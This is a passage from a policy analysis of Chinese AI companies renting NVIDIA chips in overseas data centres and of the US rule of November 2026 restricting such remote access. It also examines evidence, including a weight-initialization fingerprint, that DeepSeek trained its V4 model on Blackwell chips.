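ByteDance is also the anchor tenant of Bridge Data Centres' MY06 site in Johor, according to DCD's *TikTok owner ByteDance to expand Malaysia data center footprint*. The site opened with 110 megawatts in 2022, before most of the demand for large AI clusters arose, so some of its capacity may still serve TikTok's ordinary business.

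On the Indonesian island of Batam, Oracle planned to be the sole tenant of DayOne buildings that could support at least 120 megawatts. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, counts Batam among the sites whose users are likely Chinese. That may well be right, but Oracle has many other customers, and the lease doesn't show who uses the machines.

### ByteDance's smaller suppliers

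Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, had been renting H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger plan for 500 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, or 36,000 chips in all (about 90,000 H100e). Aolani would buy the racks through Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, and would own and run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. NVIDIA said such a cluster was legal if its builders had followed the export rules.

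The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was operating about $100 million worth at the time, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. A company of that size would need a lot of outside money, and a long contract with ByteDance would be the obvious way to raise it. The price works out at $5 million a rack, well above the $3.2 million Megaspeed agreed to pay for newer racks. The Aolani figure may include networking and storage, or it may be too high.

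Counting plans like this one as capacity is risky, as Nscale's history with ByteDance shows. In April 2025 Nscale was trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the basis of a pending partnership with ByteDance, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). In its offering document, Nscale proposed 27,000 GB200 chips for ByteDance in Norway, The Edge Singapore reported. ByteDance rented 2,304 B200s there in 2025, less than a tenth of the number proposed.

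The Norwegian chips are nevertheless the best-documented part of ByteDance's foreign capacity, because Nscale has also filed to list in the United States. Spring paid Nscale about $24 million in 2025, or 73% of Nscale's revenue. Nscale's prospectus mentions Spring only in an appendix and does not name ByteDance.

### Alibaba, Tencent and INF Tech

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models partly in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report that TechSpot summarises. Data-centre operators there saw more demand from Chinese companies after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. The report doesn't include a chip count for Alibaba's training, but orders for about 36,000 chips in Megaspeed's records match Alibaba's contracts and give an idea of the scale.

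Tencent began renting chips abroad later, or did so more quietly. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider, Tan reports. The chips are near Osaka, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). Tencent then arranged to rent about 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for five years, but Oracle cancelled the contract in November 2026.

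INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Tan considers this enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The cluster would certainly be small for a company trying to match the best American models, but ChinaTalk counts any cluster of more than 2,000 chips as large enough for advanced training.

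| User | Owner of the chips | Place | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | Johor | perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | analysts' forecast for summer 2026 |
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 90,000 | press report of a plan |
| ByteDance | Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200 | 5,800 | company filing |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed | mainly Malaysia | 36,000 H200 and GB300 | 63,000 | orders in internal records |
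| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | near Osaka | 15,000 B200 | 37,500 | press report |
| Tencent | Oracle | Southeast Asia | 100,000, type unknown | unknown | press report; cancelled |
| INF Tech | not named | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | press report |

In this table, the largest number has the weakest evidence, and the only one from a company filing is tied for the smallest.

### Can a company train a model from 4,000 kilometres away?

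ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that latency probably rules out large training runs on rented chips. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, and a signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 45 milliseconds. Whether this delay matters depends on what data has to travel between the two places.

If a company split one training run between Beijing and Johor, and the chips had to exchange results 100 times in sequence during each step, the delay alone would add 4.5 seconds to every step. The chips would spend much of their time waiting. If all the chips are in Johor, only instructions and progress reports travel between the two cities, and an extra twentieth of a second makes no practical difference to those.

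The training data also has to reach Johor, but mostly only once. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about 13 hours. Video is far larger, so a company like ByteDance might need weeks or a faster connection, but the constraint would still be bandwidth rather than latency.

The reported training abroad also suggests that the foreign clusters are suitable for training. According to the Financial Times' sources, they handled portions of the large-scale training runs for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. "Portions" could mean that only a few early stages or experiments ran abroad. But 24 часа's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies use foreign capacity especially for training, and they would be unlikely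 to spend billions on clusters that were unsuitable for it.

ChinaTalk seems to have changed its view. In its November model, it counts rented clusters as part of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced AI models, and considers them better suited to this than most domestic chips because the clusters are larger.

Chinese limits on sending user data abroad, which a reader of the April article considered the bigger obstacle, affect some kinds of training much more than others. A developer can teach a model language from public web pages without exporting anyone's personal data. Improving the model abroad with conversations from millions of Chinese users would be harder. That later stage takes far fewer chips, so the developer could do it in China, or it could remove the personal data before sending the conversations abroad.

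Serving Chinese users from Johor would mean constantly sending their questions abroad. TechSpot reports that Chinese companies increasingly run their finished models on domestic chips, as one would expect if data rules were the main constraint. But Beijing also wants them to use domestic chips for inference, and those chips are better at inference than at training, so we can't tell from this pattern how much the data rules matter.

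These rules are less of a problem for serving customers outside China. ByteDance can use computing power in Malaysia to serve its many foreign users. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe for inference.

### What a provider can see

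A cloud provider knows who signed the contract, how many chips they reserved and how much electricity the chips use. It can often also tell training from inference, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them, while chatbot use rises and falls during the day.

Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. In Norway, Macquarie's loan terms required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report suspicious configurations. This was closer supervision than the export rules required, though the bank mainly wanted to protect its money.

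Renting from American providers carries an extra risk for Chinese companies, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from those providers about foreigners abroad. Tan considers this one argument for leaving rental open, since the information might show American intelligence agencies how far Chinese developers have got. A Chinese company worried about this could choose a Malaysian or Japanese provider, but ByteDance still rents from Oracle, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable for at least some of its work.

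Customers can also make themselves harder to identify by renting through shell companies, hiding their location with a virtual private network or dividing their work among several providers. Inference is easy to divide because each cluster can answer different users, but a single training run is much harder to divide because its chips have to exchange results constantly. Splitting a large run to hide it would probably slow it down.

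The US government had made little use of the information cloud providers have. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knew of no provider that shared its total rentals to China with the public or the government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rented NVIDIA chips abroad.

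### Who can end the lease

Oracle's cancellation of the Tencent contract shows how little protection a signed agreement gives a Chinese customer. Oracle dropped the deal after US officials raised concerns, before the new licence requirement existed. Tencent had agreed to pay about 30% of the $7 billion in advance, or about $2.1 billion. It is not public whether Tencent had already paid and, if so, whether it got the money back.

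Washington may not have been the only cause. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing discouraged foreign rental as firmly as it has discouraged the H200, Chinese companies could lose access even where the provider and the US government were willing to continue.

NVIDIA can also limit rentals, although it doesn't own the chips. In autumn 2026 it told cloud companies worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to customers outside China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Its sales teams stated the condition verbally, and it applies only to new contracts. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed the condition, but a cloud company that needs its next generation of chips has good reason to comply.

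If the condition applied to Aolani's plan, the company would have to rent out about 37,500 equivalent chips to other customers before it could rent 36,000 to ByteDance. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Small providers that grew by serving one Chinese company would have the most trouble, while Oracle, which has customers worldwide, should find it much easier.

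A customer that loses access to its rented chips can still keep its work. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy to China in less than half an hour. Training also requires temporary data several times that size, but a careful company can save all of it regularly and restart from the last copy. The cluster is harder to replace, because the company would need thousands of similar chips elsewhere, and there may be none available at short notice.

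### Why Chinese companies still rent

Renting is cheap compared with smuggling. The Tencent contract came to $70,000 a chip over five years, or about $1.60 an hour. In August, SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour, about half as much again, according to Infobae. (Neither Oracle nor Tencent said which chips were involved, and a long contract with a large advance payment should be cheaper anyway.)

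On China's unofficial market, an H200 costs about $106,000 as part of a server, before electricity and repairs. A B300 system that sold for about $600,000 abroad reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in autumn 2026. Judging by those prices, it was probably an eight-chip server, so the Chinese price works out to $350,000 per chip. If Oracle had offered Blackwell chips to Tencent, five years of use would have cost a fifth of that per chip, and Tencent would not have had to find its own spare parts.

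Chinese chips are a closer competitor on price. At September prices, an H100's worth of computing power from Ascend 950DTs costs around $72,000 before electricity. Huawei's buyers keep the chips, but they may have trouble getting them. Tom's Hardware reports an expected domestic supply of up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about a million made abroad, against demand of well over 5 million. Companies would also have to adapt their software to train models on these chips, which are harder to use.

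The advantage is shrinking as rental prices rise. Strong demand in Southeast Asia has led to longer contracts and larger advance payments. A source told CNBC about a proposal to charge Moonshot 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 53 billion yuan, up 176% from a year earlier, partly because of prepayments for computing power.

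The largest companies would like to own more of the chips they use abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, which cites a disclosure by the US House of Representatives on 19 November. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Both companies could rent Blackwells, which are newer and more advanced, but they were prepared to buy H200s that no cloud provider could take away.

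## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that requires a US licence for large rentals of this kind. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Operators need one to start providing that much to Chinese companies with chips they already have. ByteDance's cluster in Norway, one of the smallest known rentals, is nearly seven times over the limit, and Oracle's reported cluster in Johor is more than a thousand times over it.

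BIS will review applications for such rentals case by case rather than ban the rentals, so the rule's effect depends on how many applications it approves and whether it can find the providers that don't apply.

### Earlier attempts to control rentals

For years BIS told companies that cloud computing was outside its rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

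The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips instead. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required licences worldwide and set quotas for many countries. A quota for Malaysia would also have limited how much computing power Malaysian data centres could rent out, whoever their customers were.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), and it issued the replacement 18 months later.

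In the meantime BIS relied on guidance. In May 2025 it warned suppliers about cloud companies that trained AI models for Chinese customers, because the models might be used for weapons programmes or military intelligence, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. A provider could still decide that a customer building a shopping assistant posed no such risk. A year later BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences to get chips, according to CM Trade Law (2026). But BIS (2026) said genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had.

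Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. He argued that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

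The bill's failure matters for the new rule because BIS had asked Congress to pass the bill, apparently believing it needed the extra power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. The firm also notes that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it.

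### How the requirement works

BIS has tried to avoid the problem of authority by continuing to regulate chips rather than the rental service. Under the new section 744.24 of its regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access above the limit. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

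BIS treats a change in the use of chips already in place as a transfer. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully imports 2,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, loses those customers and rents the chips to Alibaba. Although the chips haven't moved, BIS considers this a "transfer (in-country)", for which the company needs a licence. The same applies if the company bought the chips after someone else imported them.

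Oracle and other American companies get no exemption for their data centres abroad. The requirement applies to any product that contains the chips, so a provider cannot avoid it by buying servers from a foreign manufacturer.

BIS also counts some computing power that no Chinese company rents. If a Japanese firm rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and trains a model on them for a Chinese carmaker, the data centre needs a licence although its only customer is Japanese. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that providing models to a Chinese company is enough. Read literally, the rule could cover a European developer with one Chinese subscriber. BIS probably has larger arrangements in mind, but data centre operators will have to ask customers what they do with their models.

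### Twelve million TPP

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the TPP of all the chips in a group added together. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The limit therefore allows up to 757 H100s. The National Law Review (2026) gives the equivalent for newer hardware as 334 B200s, 223 B300s, or four racks of 72 B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this limit.

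Below the limit, a developer could still do research, train small models and adapt existing ones, but the limit is too low for training the kind of model that ByteDance and Alibaba have been building abroad. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, 757 H100s could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about four weeks. A 70-billion-parameter model would take eight months, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leaders.

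Lawyers disagree about whether an operator must add up computing power across separate Chinese customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power separately for each group of related customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks BIS has not clearly settled the question.

The rule's wording favours counting different customers' chips together. The test is how much access a data centre provides to "companies" from the listed countries, and the definition of aggregate TPP refers to a group of chips and doesn't mention individual customers. On that reading, if two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s in the same building, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence. If each customer's chips were counted separately, an operator could fill a whole campus with Chinese customers without a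 licence, as long as none rented more than 757 chips.

The total can also include chips at several sites. BIS calls data centres "linked" if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator serving Chinese customers with 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 on Batam would exceed the limit if the same software moved jobs between the two sites, but probably not if the operator ran them separately. An ordinary internet connection doesn't seem to be enough to make sites linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

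Because the limit applies to data centres, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers, or 14,000 in total, if none of those providers had other large Chinese customers. That could work well for running a chatbot, but not for a single large training run.

### What sellers have to ask

A chip or server supplier must now find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and must be able to show BIS what it found. The checks must cover whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS included control to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs or restructuring.

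If a data centre operator refuses to provide the information, or doesn't have it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A cloud company whose contracts forbid it to name its customers may therefore be unable to buy chips until it changes those contracts.

When a supplier ships without a licence, it must warn the buyer in writing that a later change of use could require one. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of these warnings. An operator that later rents the chips to a Chinese company would have trouble claiming it had not been warned.

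The rule should work well against openly Chinese customers. Alibaba's Apex and ByteDance's Spring were subsidiaries with traceable owners, so an honest provider would be unlikely to miss them. The rule is weaker against a provider that lies, because faking a customer list is much easier than producing the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

### Ninety days for existing customers

A data centre that was already providing "a significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. It could miss that deadline if BIS is as slow with its application as it has been with those of chip designers.

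BIS didn't define "significant volume", though it presumably means more than 12 million TPP. It is also unclear what happens to an operator that misses the deadline. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", and WilmerHale could not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that needed no more American chips might risk continuing anyway. Most cloud companies can't take that risk, because they will want NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

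### TikTok's recommendations and American data centres

The rule exempts computing power that a company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content. ByteDance depends on such a system to choose videos for TikTok's users. The supplier must report the Chinese company's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. The exemption does not cover any system that also generates text, images, video or software.

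ByteDance could benefit a lot from the exemption, because much of the capacity it leases in Southeast Asia is reportedly for video and online shopping. But the same chip can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model at night, and an inspector would need usage records to tell the difference. The exemption may also last only 90 days. Katten found that the rule's preamble contradicts its text, because under the preamble operators that serve recommender systems also need a licence after that period.

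The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips that stay in the US have never been exported, and a "transfer (in-country)" can take place only in a foreign country, as The National Law Review explains. If ByteDance lost access to a cluster in Johor, it could rent the same number of chips in Texas without a licence.

American agencies can observe a cluster more easily in the United States than abroad, which is probably why Chinese companies preferred to rent elsewhere. It also helps explain this arrangement, which otherwise seems at odds with the rule's aim of keeping computing power from China.

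### Five countries at risk of diversion

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher than normal risk that somebody there will pass them on. The requirement applies to all users, whatever the quantity. The 12 million TPP limit does not apply, and Holland & Knight note that BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities. For example, a Malaysian hospital group now needs a US licence for a single H100 server.

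Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country licence. Their suppliers must instead report monthly on the parties to each transaction and the number and destination of the chips. Oracle could therefore import B300s to Johor without a country licence but would still need a remote-access licence if it used them for ByteDance. A Malaysian cloud company would need a country licence even to serve Malaysians. The exemption gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in all five markets, although the Megaspeed case gives BIS a reason to worry more about local operators.

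The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and a worse export control status among the possible penalties.

The rule treats the United Arab Emirates separately. Holland & Knight describe a new licence requirement with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies, while Greenberg Traurig describe favourable terms that BIS had granted in an earlier rule. Both are probably describing the same arrangement, since most Middle Eastern countries already needed licences before 2025. Approved Emirati companies can get chips more easily than unapproved ones, but the exception removes only the country's licence requirement, so the worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them.

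### Was renting already illegal?

The most disputed part of the rule is its interpretation of an existing requirement. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most companies took this to mean an entity that received the chips. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS asserts that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited in this way. According to BIS, it also covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and chips in a data centre where one Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

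The 50% test and the new limit can give different answers, as four imaginary data centres show.

| Chips in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | Over the new limit? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 500 (5%) | 7.9 million | no | no |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (10%) | 15.8 million | yes | no |
| 600 H100s | 400 (67%) | 6.3 million | no | yes |
| 2,304 B200s | 2,304 (100%) | 82.9 million | yes | yes |

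The 50% test therefore covers small providers that depend on one Chinese customer, even if they stay below 12 million TPP. Katten notes that BIS still presumes it will deny most direct sales to Chinese companies, and it might treat a majority rental the same way.

BIS's reading has some basis in the text, because "for" is broader than "to" and could reasonably cover the machines that Megaspeed bought against Alibaba's deposits. Prosecutors may want to apply that reading to those purchases.

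BIS's claim that it has always held this view is hard to accept, though. The only example of such an entity in its regulation is a Chinese cloud provider located abroad, which would possess the chips itself. When BIS created the requirement in 2023, it also asked the public what to do about rented chips, which would be odd if it had just restricted them. It left its cloud computing opinions in place and later asked Congress for a law. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the claim "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks it.

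A criminal case would be difficult on this theory alone, because prosecutors must prove that a company broke the law wilfully. Civil penalties don't require proof of wilfulness. Even without a penalty, a provider must decide whether to report old contracts that its lawyers considered legal at the time.

NVIDIA may have anticipated BIS's reading. It introduced its 51% condition for cloud companies earlier the same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. That condition keeps any Chinese customer below BIS's 50% line, but it doesn't ensure compliance with the new limit, which a tenth of a large data centre's chips can exceed.

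### Reactions

China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 17 November that the rule violated understandings between the two governments and that China would take unspecified "necessary measures" (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). Trump had left for Asia on the day of the announcement and was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen that week.

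John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it would close loopholes that China had exploited for years. Senators are considering further measures, including tracking chips and aligning allies' restrictions with US ones. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the timing to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The scandal may explain why the rule came out in November, but BIS had been promising a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule since May 2025.

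The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. The announcement was not a response to the rule, but the disclosures could help BIS considerably. For example, BIS could question a campus that reports enough power for 50,000 chips but customers for only 10,000.

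The investment bank Jefferies forecast that NVIDIA would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in sales. At the $45,000 a chip that Megaspeed paid for its newest hardware, this would be about 1 million to 1.4 million chips, roughly three or four times the number in all known rental deals that were still in effect. Jefferies therefore seems to have assumed either many undisclosed rentals or a wider fall in sales to Southeast Asia. NVIDIA may also lose less than the forecast if other customers would buy the same chips. Its factory capacity is scarce, so it may be able to sell chips meant for Johor to buyers elsewhere, such as in Texas.

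Analysts in China expect domestic chipmakers to gain. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told NPR that the rule would slow China's AI companies but leave its chipmakers with "the whole Chinese market" (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Huawei can't benefit much from that market until it can make more chips. Paul Triolo, a technology policy expert at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, thinks supply could start to improve in 2027. Until then, a company that loses its foreign cluster is more likely to go without or turn to smugglers.

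### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS can't easily punish a Malaysian company in Malaysia, but it can cut off the company's supply of American chips. That threat is strong against any cloud company that wants to grow, and much weaker against a shell company set up to serve one Chinese customer for the life of one generation of chips.

Detection is the harder problem, since a Chinese developer can rent through a front company. BIS, which was already losing staff, now has to judge licence applications from data centres around the world while it reads monthly reports from five countries. A very large cluster is still difficult to hide, because someone has to supply tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity for a town, and few customers outside China would need that much in Johor. Enforcement will probably be much better at stopping another contract as large as Oracle's than at finding a few thousand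 chips rented through a shell company in Singapore.

By early December, no licence under the new rule had become public, and no provider had announced cutting off a Chinese customer because of it. ByteDance's suppliers have until 17 February to get permission, and BIS has not said whether it would let them keep clusters hundreds of times larger than the limit.

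## DeepSeek and the chips behind its models

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, has probably used chips from most of the sources described so far. It trained its V3 model on NVIDIA chips that Chinese companies could legally buy. It seems to have trained V4 on NVIDIA's Blackwells, which they could not legally buy, and it now serves many users with Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing reportedly planned to let it buy some H200s. DeepSeek described V3's training in full but has never named the chips it used to train V4.

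### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the chip-hours:

- 2,664,000 for pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text;
- 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts;
- 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant.

The total, 2,788,000 hours, is about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the widely quoted training cost, which covers only the final run. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final run may take a fifth or less of the computing power a developer spends on a model. If V3's took a fifth, the whole project would have taken the full cluster more than nine months.

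DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s is plausible. Its engineers repeated the claim in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and 2,048 chips is less than 2% of the H800s that NVIDIA sold to China before October 2023.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two larger models, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, so it uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. DeepSeek trained each model on more than 30 trillion tokens. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reports say DeepSeek trains on Ascend chips, but that the company has not disclosed this in its model cards or technical reports.

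The V4 paper hints that DeepSeek trained the model on NVIDIA chips. In explaining how DeepSeek made training repeatable, it refers to "SMs", NVIDIA's name for the processor cores in its chips. The paper also discusses the backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust the parameters, which happens only in training. DeepSeek tested one important program on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips, but that program also speeds up the running of a finished model, so the test doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends.

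### The failed run of 2025

The Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported that DeepSeek suffered a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). It attributed V4's delay partly to moving the training software from NVIDIA to Huawei's Ascend chips, and partly to changes in how the company made decisions. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, and that after several failures DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

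DeepSeek has not confirmed either account. 36Kr's insider said the company was having trouble adapting to new chips at the time, but did not say that the failed run used Ascends. Training logs or an engineer willing to be named could show whether it did. The story is still plausible, because DeepSeek had political reasons to try Ascends and V4 arrived late.

### Which chips trained V4?

News reports at V4's release disagreed about which chips were used to train it. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware also wrote that the model was trained on them. ChinaTalk concluded that V4 "was still trained on Nvidia chips". According to AI Proem's *Part 2*, Huawei made the most specific claim, that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training.

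The "part" Huawei's chips handled could be very small. Huawei didn't say which stage of training they were used for, and post-training took less than 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, though its share has probably grown a lot since then. In much of modern post-training, the model writes many answers that are then scored, which is closer to inference than to pre-training. To confirm a larger role, Huawei or DeepSeek would have to publish chip-hours by stage, as DeepSeek did for V3.

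Other reports suggested that DeepSeek had used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand that smugglers had taken out of data centres in other countries. NVIDIA said it had seen no evidence of such an operation, called it far-fetched and promised to pursue any tips. Early in 2026, an unnamed senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on NVIDIA's most advanced chips. Neither The Information nor the official provided technical evidence.

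Unemployment Labs published such evidence on 12 November 2026. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, the researcher Will DePue showed that a model's published parameters can reveal the type of chip it was trained on.

Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a single number, the seed. It divides this job among many workers, whose number depends on the layout of the chip's cores. With four workers, the first would fill positions 1, 5 and 9, but with five it would fill 1, 6 and 11. Training changes nearly all of these numbers, but a few stay the same, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training text. Finding a seed and a core layout that reproduce the unchanged numbers therefore identifies the type of chip.

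DePue tested this on real chips. An H100 reproduced the surviving values in V3. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of numbers he had selected from V4-Flash, as Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, reports. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, though DePue could not completely rule out a specially configured AMD chip for that model. (China can't legally import that chip without a licence either.)

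The match shows only which chip created the starting values. DeepSeek could have created them on one Blackwell server and copied them to a cluster of Ascends. But developers normally create the values on the cluster that will do the training, and DeepSeek had no obvious reason to do otherwise. The match and the wording of DeepSeek's own paper therefore make it very likely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwells. Huawei's claim can still be true if DeepSeek used Ascends for some of the later work.

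DePue estimates that training V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and V4-Flash 1,000 to 1,500 for six to eight weeks. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which is close to the true figure. The V4 estimates are consistent with The Information's report of "several thousand" chips, but they are equally consistent with DeepSeek having rented the chips.

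### Smuggled or rented?

The fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were. The published parameters would look the same whether DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells in China or on rented ones in, say, Malaysia. Until the rule of November 2026, DeepSeek could generally rent that many chips legally.

V4-Pro's match with the GB200 or GB300 is slight evidence that DeepSeek rented the chips abroad, because NVIDIA mostly sells them in racks of 72, which are harder to smuggle and install than eight-chip servers. But a GB300 rack turned up in Shanghai, and the US official said the training took place in China. Nobody has published serial numbers from a Chinese data centre, which would support the smuggling claim, or a lease and usage records from a foreign provider, which would support the innocent explanation.

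DeepSeek has since shown publicly that it has access to Blackwells. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* reports that the software supported only Blackwells and Huawei's Ascend 950s, and that DeepSeek had measured its speed only on NVIDIA chips. Those chips must have been Blackwells, since DeepInfer doesn't support older NVIDIA chips. DeepSeek didn't say where the Blackwells were.

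### Why serving a model is easier than training one

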